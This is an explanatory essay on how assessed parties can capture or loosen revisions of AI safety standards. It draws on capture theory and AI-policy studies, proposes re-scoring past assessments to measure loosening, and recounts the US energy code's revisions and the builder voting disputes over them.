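# Capture in the revision of AI safety standards: how assessed parties loosen standards and which safeguards prevent it

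## How standards are revised and what counts as capture

A standard is a document that records an agreed way to make, test or manage something. Many standards exist so that products fit together, such as those for the shape of a plug or the format of a web page. Safety standards instead set a level of protection that a product or organisation must reach, and somebody then checks whether it does, which is called conformity assessment. Building codes and the security rules for shops that take payment cards both work this way.

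Standards for artificial intelligence are newer. A joint committee of ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, has published dozens since 2017, most of them on management and terminology (Mueller and Yoo, 2025, *Taking Standards Seriously*). In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing standards to support the European Union's AI Act. AI developers also publish their own safety frameworks, which say which risks they test for and what they will do at each level of risk.

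Standards bodies, the organisations that publish standards, replace each edition every few years as technology changes. Most of the people who know enough to write the next edition work for the assessed parties, the organisations it will be used to judge. Loosening and capture are two problems that can arise, and they are easy to confuse. Loosening is a reduction in what a standard demands of an unchanged product or organisation, whatever the cause. Capture occurs when assessed parties steer a rule away from the public interest and towards their own. A committee that drops a requirement because it turned out to protect nobody has loosened the standard without capture. Assessed parties can also capture a revision without loosening the standard, for instance by blocking a better test that the evidence supports.

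### How a voluntary document gains force

Almost every standard begins as a voluntary document and gains force when someone with power over the assessed party requires it. A legislature can do this by reference, for example by passing a law that new houses must meet a certain building code. If the law names a specific edition, a looser edition doesn't change the legal requirement until lawmakers adopt it, but if the law names only the standard, each revision can take legal effect without another vote.

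Under European law, by contrast, the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard. A product that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat it as meeting the law unless they can show otherwise. A weak clause in the standard therefore makes the law easier to satisfy.

Private parties can also require compliance with a standard. Card companies write the payment security standard into their contracts, and a shop that wants to accept cards has to comply. An insurer may ask for a certificate before it offers cover. Mueller and Yoo note that a company facing a negligence claim can offer its adherence to a widely accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care, though the evidence does not settle the case. Loosening a standard can therefore both reduce what an assessed party has to do and improve its defence when someone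 gets hurt.

### The steps of a revision

The vocabulary differs from body to body, but most revisions pass through something like these steps.

1. Proposal. Somebody asks the body to open the standard, or the calendar does it (ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years). The body then fixes the scope, and a subject that falls outside it usually has to wait for the next edition.
2. Drafting. A small working group or the body's own staff writes the text. This can take years, and the people who can attend every meeting shape most of the wording.
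3. Comment. The body circulates the draft. Members, and often outsiders, send in objections and replacement text, which the drafters accept or reject.
4. Vote. Members cast ballots, or a chair judges whether they have reached consensus. Consensus does not mean unanimity: ISO and the IEC define it as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important interest.
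5. Appeal. A participant who lost can complain, often on the ground that the body broke its own procedure.
6. Publication. The body issues the new edition.
7. Transition date. Assessed parties get months or years before anyone judges them against the new text. A strict requirement with a distant date demands nothing in the meantime.

Assessed parties can press for changes at each of these points, and how hard they can press depends largely on staff time. Mueller and Yoo write that large companies often employ specialists who do nothing but standards work, so they can answer every incoming proposal and file many of their own. Civil society groups have to fit the same work around everything else they do. Mueller and Yoo cite the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which listed the main barriers to these groups as eligibility rules, the time required, complicated procedures, industry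 dominance, and lack of awareness or interest. A standards body can therefore receive nearly all its text from industry even when it has no formal bar to entry.

### Who writes, who votes, who pays

Four long-established standards bodies divide the powers over revision differently. ISO works through national standards organisations. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that computers use to exchange data online. The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (the PCI Council) is the card companies' own body for protecting card data. The International Code Council publishes model building codes that American states and cities adopt as law.

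| Body | Who writes | Who votes | Who enforces | Who pays if the standard is too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | Experts whom national standards bodies nominate | National standards bodies, one vote each | Not ISO: certifiers, customers, and regulators that refer to the standard | Customers and members of the public who rely on a certificate |
| IETF | Volunteers, on mailing lists open to anyone | Nobody: chairs judge "rough consensus" and a steering group approves the text | Nobody: developers adopt the protocol or ignore it | Internet users, and the network operators who repair the damage |
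| PCI Council | Council staff and card companies, with comments from shops, banks and assessors | The card companies | Card companies and banks, by contract | Banks that issue cards, through fraud; card companies, through lost trust; shops, after a breach |
| International Code Council | Anyone may propose a change; committees review it | Government officials for most codes; for the energy code, a committee that includes builders | State and local building departments, once the code is law | Later owners and tenants |

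The last column matters most for capture. When card data leaks, part of the loss falls on the companies that control the payment standard, so they have a financial reason to keep it strict, and the shops that must comply have no vote on it. A builder is in nearly the opposite position, because he saves money immediately by installing thin insulation and somebody else pays the heating bills for decades. ISO and the IETF fall somewhere between, because the companies taking part also buy certified products and run networks, but the ordinary users who bear much of the harm are rarely involved. A serious accident with an AI model would hurt its developer through lawsuits and lost reputation, but much of the damage could fall on people who never dealt with the company. A standard that AI developers write for themselves is therefore closer to the builder's case than to the card companies'.

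### Why assessed parties tend to prevail

The best-known account of capture is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation they live under and shape it for their own benefit. Stigler reasoned that an industry has more incentive than the public to pay attention to its regulation. By his estimate, American quotas on oil imports cost consumers at least 5 billion dollars a year, but each consumer lost too little to study the subject, let alone vote on it, while the refiners had every reason to study it. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries gains ten determined opponents but little public support, because most people never learn of the refusal.

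The same logic predicts where capture should fail: wherever somebody on the other side also has a large stake. Stigler found a hint of this in his data on when American states began to license occupations. Veterinarians were the only group in his sample with a well-defined set of customers, the livestock farmers, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed them later. (He admitted that the licensing results as a whole were not robust.)

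The accounting scholar Karthik Ramanna, who studied how American accounting rules are written, describes a more extreme version that he calls a "thin political market". Here the rule is so technical that only the companies subject to it follow the debate, and those same companies hold the knowledge needed to write it. Stigler's consumers could in principle have hired an economist, but a rule-maker in a thin market struggles to find any independent second opinion. Much of safety standardisation looks like this, and AI more than most, because often only the developer knows the details of how a frontier model behaves under test.

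Capture can also happen without political favours. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) examines how the US Environmental Protection Agency makes rules on pollution and toxic substances. The law requires an agency to consider everything it receives but does not require senders to be brief. Letters, meetings, memoranda, formal comments and petitions pile up until agency staff can barely keep pace and the poorer interest groups drop out. Wagner calls this result information capture, and the lack of limits on senders "filter failure". A party can win by outlasting the others, without persuading anyone. On her account, this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, or when the dominant companies have no plan to manipulate anything. Mueller and Yoo cite one count in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the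 agency as public interest groups did.

Some scholars also describe a softer mechanism, in which regulators come to think as the industry does. Engstrom (2013) calls this a "creeping colonization of ideas." This is easy to imagine on a standards committee, where most members share a profession and some may have shared an employer, but it is very hard to prove.

### What it takes to show capture

These theories explain why capture might happen, but they do not show that a particular rule is captured. Even Stigler's own evidence is ambiguous. He found that states with shorter railway hauls set tighter weight limits on trucks, and he read this as railways suppressing a competitor that was strongest over short distances. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report a rival explanation from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Thinly populated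 states have long railway hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have set the same limits. Carrigan and Coglianese also note that industry fought much of the consumer and environmental regulation of Stigler's era and lost.

Carpenter and the historian David Moss have proposed a demanding test for capture. Whoever alleges it should state what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could overturn, and show that the rule moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of American AI policy by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses a shorter definition, based partly on Carpenter's, in which capture is an outcome against the public interest that results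 from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes lobbying that changes nothing and bad rules that officials arrived at by themselves.

The requirement of intent is hard to reconcile with Wagner's account, in which nobody may have planned the flood of information. This disagreement matters less to somebody running a revision, because a committee overwhelmed by comments needs a remedy whether or not anyone meant to overwhelm it. Intent does matter when someone publicly accuses a named company of capture.

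In AI, the harder requirement is to establish what the public interest was. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what AI regulation should aim for and collected 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but the goals also included innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. A reviser who drops a costly test can nearly always cite one of these goals as justification.

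Capture does not always weaken rules. In Stigler's theory, an industry most wants the state to give it control over who may enter the market, and he mentions building trade unions that used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials. Carrigan and Coglianese point to the grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms from a new requirement and so raises newcomers' relative costs. A generous transition date can have some of the same effect if it applies only to established firms. For AI, Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that technology-specific laws tend to entrench incumbents, which have the most reason to shape them and the organisation to do it. Wei's interviewees were less worried about this. Only three discussed using AI policy against competitors, and one of them said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.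 Another suggested, plausibly, that large companies may want their existing practice written into law, which costs them nothing and forces rivals to match it.

### The case for letting assessed parties take part

Few people who have written a standard would recommend excluding assessed parties to prevent capture. Mueller and Yoo argue at length for the opposite approach, in which open bodies write private standards with industry present. They consider this the best available way to govern AI, better than conventional regulation.

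Mueller and Yoo's main argument is that the people who build and deploy AI systems see the failures first and know which countermeasures work outside the laboratory. Governments cannot easily hire these people, since starting salaries for new AI PhDs could reach 800,000 dollars, according to 2024 press reports they cite. A few generalists would not be enough, because the expertise differs between fields such as medical diagnosis and driving. A committee without such people may write tests that nobody can run, or that measure the wrong thing. Their cautionary example is the Clipper Chip, encryption hardware that the American government designed in the 1990s with a way in for law enforcement. Few adopted it, a researcher published serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

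The case for involving companies also rests on adoption. Companies will ignore a voluntary standard if its requirements are unworkable, and then it protects no one, however strict it is. In Mueller and Yoo's view, companies that helped write a standard are also more likely to follow it in earnest instead of ticking boxes.

Some defenders of standards bodies accept that capture is a risk but argue that it also affects government agencies, so a fair comparison sets real standards bodies against real regulators. They add that the industry is divided, since chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and firms that build applications on other firms' models want different things, and that companies choosing a lax standard would face public anger and perhaps legislation. They also argue that design can help. A body might require consensus within each stakeholder group instead of among all participants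 together, pay for under-represented groups to attend, and manage conflicts of interest. Their example is ICANN, which coordinates internet names. It has an elaborate structure for balancing interests, but people still complain that the companies selling domain names have too much influence.

These arguments apply unevenly to a revision. The argument from knowledge still holds, but it supports hearing assessed parties and does not by itself justify giving them votes. The argument from adoption is much weaker once a law or contract compels compliance, because companies can no longer decline to follow the standard. The industry is divided, but firms that compete on everything else may still agree that assessment should be cheaper. The threat of legislation seems the weakest support of all. Mueller and Yoo cite a sharp rise in hostility to the administrative state in Washington as a reason to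 prefer standards, but that hostility also makes the threat less credible. Finally, public anger depends on the public noticing that a standard is lax. Mueller and Yoo imagine a lax standard competing with a strict one from another body, where the contrast is plain. In a revision, the only rival text is the previous edition, and few people outside the committee will compare the two.

### What the evidence from AI can support

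Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. The interviewer showed each person a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in 10, and the withholding or selective release of information in 9. Most of those who feared capture were worried that it would lead to weak rules or none. Still, most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured.

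There is little material on standards in particular, but several interviewees said that private standards bodies are open to capture because industry has more people and money to send. One suggested that some companies might be deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies. Only one raised Wagner's problem of information overload, citing the many industry comments on a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The low count is weak evidence that overload is rare, since in early 2024 there were hardly any AI rules for industry to flood with comments.

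Interviews like these are good for finding mechanisms that leave no public trace, such as a private dinner or a friendly workshop, but they cannot show how often a mechanism works. The sample was not random, the researchers approached nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI, and 15 is the number of informed people who recognised an item on a list.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) defines 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five of the articles came from Reuters, published around three international AI summits, and 25 came from a researchers' discussion forum, where members had shared them because they concerned capture. The results depended heavily on the source of the articles and the judgement of the coders. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles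 and 3 percent of the Reuters ones. Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same for 44 and none of the same for 35, then agreed on a list through discussion.

The catalogue is a useful checklist for anyone watching a standards process, but it provides only part of the evidence of capture that Carpenter and Moss require. It records conduct, and Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not show effects on regulatory outcomes. One of the 27 mechanisms is standard-setting by consortia that exclude other stakeholders, which counts as a mechanism of capture whatever the resulting standard requires. It was not among the ten most frequent mechanisms, but it may be rare or Reuters may seldom cover committee meetings.

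## Measuring whether a revision loosened the standard

Standards bodies seldom announce that they have loosened a standard. A new edition can have more pages and requirements than the old one and still demand less of any given product, because one changed definition may undo several new clauses. Anyone who suspects that assessed parties weakened a standard must first show that it got weaker, and in which clause.

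### Six forms of loosening

The forms below cover most cases. The one-line examples are imagined clauses from an AI safety standard.

- **Lower threshold.** A chatbot had to refuse 95 percent of dangerous requests in a test, and now has to refuse 90 percent.
- **Narrower scope.** The standard covered every system on public offer and now covers only those with more than a million users.
- **Later date.** A requirement due to apply from 2027 will apply from 2029.
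- **Weaker proof.** The developer may declare that it meets a requirement that an outside laboratory used to test.
- **Added option or exemption.** A developer may skip the test if it monitors users' conversations instead.
- **Changed test method.** The pass mark stays at 95 percent, but the test contains easier requests.

Revisions of the US model energy code, the International Energy Conservation Code, include real examples of most of these. The code sets minimum levels of insulation, airtightness and equipment efficiency for new buildings, and the International Code Council revises it every three years. *Energy Savings Analysis* (Salcido, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists a simple case of a lowered threshold in the 2024 edition, which returned the required ceiling insulation to its 2018 level everywhere outside the hottest climate zone.

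*Updating State Residential Building Energy Efficiency Codes* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2012) identifies two subtler cases of loosening in the 2012 edition of the code. The air-sealing rule narrowed in scope because builders no longer had to seal the wall between two attached homes. The edition also changed the table that converts insulation requirements for timber walls into equivalents for steel-framed ones, so for the same timber requirement, the steel wall could let through 3 to 12 percent more heat on average. But the edition made the proof requirements stricter. Builders had been able to choose between a pressure test for leaks and a visual inspection, and now the pressure test was compulsory.

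Added options are the hardest kind of change to judge, because their effect depends on who uses them. The 2003 edition let builders find their local requirements either from a city's temperature records, as before, or from a new set of maps. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Updating State Residential Building Energy Efficiency Codes* (2011), the maps gave laxer requirements in about 10 percent of cities and stricter ones in about 20 percent. A builder who always chose the laxer option would have faced a looser code. The department expected most builders to use the maps because they were simpler, without ever noticing the difference. That is a reasonable assumption about a small building firm, but an AI developer with a compliance department would probably notice the difference and choose the laxer option.

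### Scoring the same systems under both editions

The most direct way to measure loosening is to hold the products still and change only the standard.

1. Keep a fixed set of past assessments, including the evidence behind each verdict, such as test scores and documents. The set must contain failures, because a collection of certified systems can never show a fail turning into a pass. Someone other than the drafters should choose it before a draft exists.
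2. Score every system in the set under both editions. If one edition lacks a requirement, count that as a pass under that edition, since it demands nothing there. If a clause offers options, assume the developer takes the easiest.
3. Count the verdicts that flip, in each direction.
4. Attribute each flip to a clause, by restoring the old clauses one at a time and seeing which restoration reverses it. Some flips need two changes together, such as an easier test and a lower pass mark, and the record should name both.
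5. Weight the flips by severity, meaning the harm that could follow if a system did not meet the requirement. Fix the weights before counting, or anyone who dislikes the answer will adjust them.

Two of the six forms need extra care. To catch a later date, the assessor has to score both editions as they would apply on a particular day, say a year after publication. Weaker proof is harder to measure, because the assessor cannot tell from old records whether a developer whose system failed an outside test would have admitted the failure in a declaration. The assessor should therefore report a range, with one figure that assumes every developer declares truthfully and another that assumes every developer declares a pass.

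In an invented example, an assessor judges ten AI systems against 20 requirements each, giving 200 verdicts. Under the old edition of the standard, 130 of them (65 percent) are passes. When the assessor re-scores the same evidence under the new edition, 18 fails become passes and 6 passes become fails, which brings the total to 142 passes (71 percent). The systems have not changed, so the 6-point rise comes entirely from the looser standard.

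A year later the assessor judges the next ten systems under both editions. They score 80 percent under the new edition and 72 percent under the old one. Using only the new edition's score, the industry can announce that its pass rate has risen 15 points, from 65 to 80 percent.

| Invented pass rates | Old edition | New edition |
|---|---|---|
| This year's systems | 65% | 71% |
| Next year's systems | 72% | 80% |

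In the first column, the systems improved by 7 points against an unchanged standard. The other 8 points, from 72 to 80, come from loosening the standard.

The same change of text therefore makes a difference of 6 points on one set of systems and 8 on the other, and both figures are correct. Changing a clause changes the verdict only for systems that fall between the old requirement and the new one. Suppose the new edition cut the pass mark for refusing dangerous requests from 95 to 90 percent. This year most systems score in the 80s and fail either way, so the cut lets only one or two more pass. By next year several have climbed to 92, and the same cut lets four more pass. Some of the newer systems may also already meet the clauses that the new edition tightened, so fewer passes turn into fails. Inflation figures differ in the same way depending on whether economists price last year's shopping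 basket or this year's.

Publishing both figures is more useful than averaging them. The 6-point figure is what the committee could have known when it voted, and the 8-point figure is the effect on the systems assessed under the new edition.

Counting verdicts can also get the direction of a change wrong. Suppose the 18 new passes all came from dropping two record-keeping duties, and the 6 new fails came from a harder test of whether a system helps users build weapons. If each changed verdict is weighted 1 for record-keeping and 5 for weapons, the loosening comes to 18 and the tightening to 30, so the edition got stricter on balance even though the pass rate rose. If the 18 had concerned weapons and the 6 had concerned records, the pass rate would have been the same, but the loosening would have been 90 and the tightening 6.

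### The American energy code as a precedent

American law has required a comparison between editions of the energy code since the 1990s. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Model Energy Code Determinations* page, the Energy Conservation and Production Act gives the Secretary of Energy 12 months after each revision to determine whether it would improve energy efficiency in homes. If the Secretary finds that it would, each state has two years to review its own code and decide whether to update it to match. A state may decline if it gives reasons. Commercial buildings have a separate standard, and states must match its new edition if the department finds an improvement. Otherwise, they must match the last edition that the department found to be an improvement.

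Researchers at the department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compare the editions in two stages, as Salcido and colleagues describe for the 2024 edition. They first mark every approved change as cutting energy use, raising it or doing neither, then simulate the changes that matter most. Their computer model has 32 standard homes, covering two building types, each with four kinds of foundation and four kinds of heating. They set up each home twice, once to just meet the old edition and once to just meet the new one, and run all 64 versions in 18 places from Honolulu to Fairbanks. They combine the 1,152 results into a national average, weighted by how many homes builders start in each climate zone. The main measure is site energy, which is the energy the home itself uses, roughly as recorded on its utility bills.

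This method simulates the least efficient homes that each edition allows, whereas re-scoring uses past assessments of real cases. It works because the effects of a thinner ceiling and a tighter window can both be measured in energy and added together. AI requirements have no such common unit, so the severity weights have to stand in for one.

The table below gives the site-energy findings, with the dates from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Previous Determinations* page and the notices themselves.

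| Edition | Compared with | Site energy saved | Finding published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2000 | No figure; not enough to count as an improvement | July 2011 |
| 2006 | 2003 | 1% | July 2011 |
| 2009 | 2006 | 14% | July 2011 |
| 2012 | 2009 | No overall figure; found an improvement | May 2012 |
| 2015 | 2012 | 0.98% | June 2015 |
| 2018 | 2015 | 1.68% | December 2019 |
| 2021 | 2018 | 9.38% | July 2021 |
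| 2024 | 2021 | 7.80% | December 2024 |

*National Energy and Cost Savings for New Single- and Multifamily Homes* (Lucas, Taylor and colleagues, 2012) partly fills the gap for 2012. It estimates that energy costs fell by 10.8 percent from the 2006 edition to the 2009 edition and by 32.1 percent from 2006 to 2012. That implies a cut of about 24 percent from 2009 to 2012, though energy cost and site energy are different measures.

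The department did not find any of the eight editions looser as a whole. It refused to call the 2003 edition an improvement but found it roughly level with the one before. Yet at least six of the eight loosened at least one requirement. Of the 273 changes in 2024, 48 cut energy use and 6 raised it, including the thinner ceilings. A standard can become much stricter overall while some of its clauses are weakened, so finding those clauses requires a clause-by-clause list of changes.

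The headline figure also rests on fewer changes than it seems to. Taylor, Mendon and colleagues (2019), in *Energy Savings Analysis*, found 14 changes in the 2018 edition that affected energy use, 11 of which reduced it, but simulated only two, on windows and lighting. The other 12 did not affect enough new homes to justify a simulation. The researchers also generally leave out the optional routes to compliance, which let a builder trade one feature against another as long as the whole house performs well enough. They have little data on how many builders use these routes, which is a fair reason for caution, but the figure could easily miss any loosening there.

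The 2015 edition of the International Energy Conservation Code turned a compulsory limit on heating-duct leakage into one that builders could trade away. The U.S. Department of Energy at first treated the trade as neutral. The Responsible Energy Codes Alliance, a group that favours strong codes, objected that removing a compulsory minimum makes the code less strict. The department agreed in principle in its *Determination Regarding Energy Efficiency Improvements in the 2015 International Energy Conservation Code* (2015), but said that its numerical analysis could not capture the effect.

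The 2021 edition of the International Energy Conservation Code moved about 400 of the 3,000 or so U.S. counties to different climate zones, most of them warmer, based on newer weather data. Insulation requirements are generally lower in warmer zones. An association of insulation manufacturers warned that ignoring the move could overstate the new edition's energy savings. The U.S. Department of Energy replied in its *Analysis Regarding Energy Efficiency Improvements in the 2021 International Energy Conservation Code* that the move was an administrative change, and left it out. An AI standard that sorts systems into risk classes could be loosened in the same way, by moving systems to a lower class without changing any requirement.

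During public comment, the National Association of Home Builders, whose members are the assessed party here, correctly pointed out that the U.S. Department of Energy had miscalculated the effect of a 2015 change to pipe insulation. The department accepted the correction and cut its estimate of energy cost savings from 0.90 to 0.73 percent.

Late findings have done more damage than wrong ones, because a finding published after the next revision cannot influence it. The department did not publish its finding on the 2003 edition until 2011, by which time two later editions had replaced it, and its finding on the 2018 edition came more than two years after that edition was published. *Unplugged*, an article by the environmental law group Earthjustice, recounts that before the 2011 findings appeared, the group wrote to the department on behalf of three campaign organisations to press for the overdue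 findings.

### When the measurer's priorities change

For years the U.S. Department of Energy kept the cost of the code separate from its finding on energy efficiency. It noted in 2015 that this part of the Act does not mention economic justification, and it told commenters in 2021 that cost-effectiveness was a different analysis. At the end of 2024, its *Determination Regarding Energy Efficiency Improvements in the 2024 International Energy Conservation Code* (2024) even encouraged states to consider optional measures that went beyond the new edition's requirements.

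Eighteen months later, under a new administration, the department published an analysis of the same edition that focused on cost. The press release *Energy Department Analysis Finds Proposed International Building Codes Would Cost Americans* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) put the extra construction cost at more than 9.2 billion dollars a year if every state adopted the edition, and at up to 14,000 dollars for a typical house. Lower energy bills would take 11 years on average to repay buyers, and up to 22 years in some cases. The department called the requirements "costly Green New Scam mandates".

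The two findings can both be true. A house can use 7.8 percent less energy and cost more to build, and an 11-year payback implies that the savings eventually cover the added cost. But the 2026 analysis compared the 2024 edition with a different baseline, the 2006 edition, so the 9.2 billion dollars includes the changes from six revisions, and the share due to the latest is unclear. That baseline is defensible for a state whose code dates from 2006, and Lucas and colleagues also used it when they reported savings, but it cannot show whether the 2024 revision was a good one.

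The department also wrote to the International Code Council, urging it to focus on affordability and to leave requirements for on-site power generation, electric vehicle infrastructure and greenhouse gas reductions out of the code. It has asked the public how to assess the code's effects on consumers. The release did not withdraw the 2024 finding, and states still have until 30 December 2026 to certify that they have reviewed their codes.

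Political pressure on the measurer has also come from the other side. An executive order of January 2021 told the U.S. Department of Energy to consider suspending, revising or rescinding its 13-month-old finding on the 2018 edition. The department turned to the 2021 edition instead.

The law has required officials of very different views to say whether a new edition of the energy code saves energy compared with an earlier one, and so far no administration has replaced that question with one about cost. Officials have had much more freedom over the timing, the publicity and the baseline for their other analyses. Whoever commissions a comparison of AI standards should therefore write down the baseline, the unit and the deadline before the first revision, and should let outsiders repeat the work. Repeating the work is fairly easy for energy codes, because the researchers publish their model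 homes and assumptions, but harder for AI, where past assessments may contain trade secrets or dangerous details. One remedy would be to give the same confidential set of past assessments to two assessors who answer to different authorities.

### Limits of the measure

Re-scoring compares the new edition with the old one, so it doesn't capture what a revision could have added but didn't. Salcido and colleagues report that the committee for the 2024 energy code approved several measures that the International Code Council's board moved to optional appendices after appeals. The published edition still improved on the previous one by 7.8 percent, so re-scoring does not count the loss of those measures as loosening.

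An unchanged standard can also protect people less each year if products become more powerful. A rule that a person must check at least 50 of an AI system's actions each day would cover half the actions of a system that takes 100 a day, but only one two-thousandth of the actions of a system that takes 100,000. Re-scoring old systems would correctly show no loosening, even though the protection had almost vanished. Some requirements can scale to avoid this. Under the 2024 energy code, an ordinary new home must earn 10 credits from a list of extra efficiency measures, but a home of more than 5,000 square feet must earn 15. For requirements that do not scale, somebody has to examine the newest systems separately to judge whether the old threshold still makes sense.

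Loosening a requirement can reduce work with almost no loss of protection. The 2015 energy code exempted fire sprinklers from the rules on sealing air leaks, and the U.S. Department of Energy rated the effect as negligible because the finished home still had to pass a pressure test. An assessor can look for the same pattern among systems that fail the old standard but pass the new one, by checking whether another requirement would catch the problem and whether those systems went on to cause harm.

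Finally, a milder edition can do more good overall if more places adopt it. With invented figures, an edition that saves 10 percent per home and governs a fifth of new homes saves 2 percent overall, while one that saves 6 percent and governs half of them saves 3 percent. The U.S. Department of Energy's percentages leave out adoption because they describe a home that meets the code. In 2015 the department estimated that the new edition would save less than 1 percent compared with the previous one, but up to 30 percent compared with the older codes that many states were still using. Wider adoption is a reasonable argument for a milder standard, but it depends on a forecast. Those who make the argument should name the states or companies they expect to adopt the milder edition, so that others can check a few years later whether they did.

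## Allocating votes: the US model energy code

The energy code has made uneven gains since 2009. Over the same period, the International Code Council changed who could vote on it, and builders, gas utilities, environmental groups and city officials fought over the rules. Their appeals left a detailed public record of what each side wanted and which votes it could win.

### The old process

Until 2021, the Council revised the energy code the same way as its other codes. The International Code Council (2021) described the steps in a letter to three committee chairs in the House of Representatives, who had asked about builders' influence. Anyone could propose a change. Staff sent it to a committee of volunteers, who heard testimony and approved, amended or rejected it. Anyone could then submit comments on the result. Only government officials could vote at the second hearing and in the online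 ballot that followed. The Council's board, 18 government officials elected by their peers, then confirmed the outcome.

Committee members came from three categories: government regulators, users (such as building owners, designers and insurers) and producers (such as builders, manufacturers and labour). The officials who cast the final votes could not have a financial stake in the outcome.

This design uses the assessed parties' knowledge but leaves the decision to other people, although in 2019 the committee in effect had the last word on most proposals. According to the International Code Council's *Report on the Code Development Process* (2020), the second hearing that year took up only 388 of 1,341 proposals, those that had drawn a public comment or a successful vote from the floor. A proposal that lost in committee and again at the second hearing could still go to the online ballot,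 but it needed a two-thirds majority there.

### The builders' seats

The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) signed an agreement with the Council in February 2002. Regional building codes still predominated, and the Council wanted builders to help write a national set and support its adoption. The association wanted a simple, separate code for houses that gave weight to affordability. The agreement, updated in 2005, gave the association's nominees a third of the voting seats on the committees for the residential code. In May 2011 the Council's board applied the same terms to the energy code, because officials had voted to align its residential provisions with those of the residential code. The board could still turn down a nominee.

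Other groups had reserved seats too. A trade association for pools and spas nominated a third of the swimming pool committee, and the American Gas Association proposed half of the fuel gas code committee. Fire chiefs and state fire marshals had seats on the fire code committee, so reserved seats do not serve only assessed parties.

Few outsiders knew the terms of the builders' agreement until *The New York Times* reported them in autumn 2019. The agreement guaranteed the industry four of the 11 voting seats on two committees, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Secret Deal Helped Housing Industry Stop Tougher Rules on Climate Change*, a digest of that report. Pro Builder's *Undisclosed ICC Agreement With NAHB Allegedly Thwarts More Stringent Building Codes* (2019) reported critics' view that four seats were enough to stop some changes. The four members would need only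 two allies to outvote the other five.

The International Code Council replied that officials had the final vote, so builders did not have disproportionate control. It also wrote, in *The code development process is open, balanced and inclusive*, that industry never had a majority on any committee and that regulators always had at least a third of the seats. But when the House chairs asked whether it had ever analysed how a committee's composition affected the energy code, the Council admitted it had done no specific analysis.

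The timing is the main evidence that the seats mattered. *ICC in a Pickle After Developers Argue City Voting Rights*, an article by the engineering consultancy DNV, contrasts the strong 2009 and 2012 editions with the weak 2015 and 2018 ones, which followed the agreement's extension in 2011. This pattern is consistent with capture, but also with other explanations. After two large revisions, the cheapest savings may already have been in the code. Officials also had the last word on the 2015 and 2018 editions and could have overruled the committee. Builders still held their third of the residential seats during the next revision, which saved 9 percent.

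### The 2019 vote

Officials voted online on the 2021 code between 19 November and 6 December 2019. According to the International Code Council, 2,026 officials from 641 public bodies took part, about a quarter of the 8,261 eligible voters. They overturned the second hearing's decision on 37 proposals, all about energy. The committee and the second hearing had both rejected 20 of the 37, and all 20 won the two-thirds majority they needed. No proposal rejected at both stages had previously won that majority since online voting began in the 2014 cycle.

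The officials cast 241,532 votes, or roughly 620 for each of the 388 proposals if the total covers only those. A few hundred people voting from the same list could therefore decide a result, and many officials had a voting guide circulated by a coalition of efficiency campaigners. NAHB complained in *Building Codes Vote Marred by ‘Zombie Proposals’ Could Impact Housing Affordability* (2020) that efficiency and environmental groups had recruited officials from sustainability and resilience departments who "simply voted their party line". It promised to challenge the credentials of some new voters.

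The Council's staff checked all 124 new public-body members and found that each met the definition of a member. Two had applied late, but their votes could not have changed any result. A five-person validation committee, including employees of the builders' association and of the Building Owners and Managers Association, certified the vote unanimously. The committee also decided, by 3 votes to 2, to tell the board that the results on energy matched one voting guide. It had not examined any other guides, and the Council noted that interest groups had been issuing such guides since before the Council existed.

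The vote therefore broke no written rule, but it exposed a disagreement over who should represent the public. The Council's bylaws let a city nominate anyone who wrote, administered or enforced its laws. Builders wanted to limit the vote to officials who work with building codes. They know better whether a requirement is practical on a building site, while a sustainability officer is closer to the people who will pay the heating bills. Either group could reasonably represent a city, but they appear to vote differently. A standards body that reserves votes for "government" therefore still has to decide which officials qualify.

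The Leading Builders of America, a group of large home builders, said that the coalition behind the guide also included members with a commercial stake in the result. A company that sells insulation gains when the code requires more of it, and by Stigler's logic it will put more effort into the vote than a householder will. In this case, that interest pushed towards a stricter code.

### The 2020 appeals and the change of process

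The builders' association and Leading Builders appealed against all 20 twice-rejected measures. The association conceded that the Council had followed the letter of its rules but argued that the result violated their "spirit and intent". In *Staff Analysis Memo*, Pfeiffer (2020), the Council's head of technical services, recommended rejecting both appeals. Appeals could deal only with breaches of procedure, and many of the builders' complaints were about the bylaws or the cost of the measures. The board agreed, and the measures stayed. But Pfeiffer also advised the Council to consider no longer letting twice-defeated proposals reach the final ballot, one of the remedies the builders had requested.

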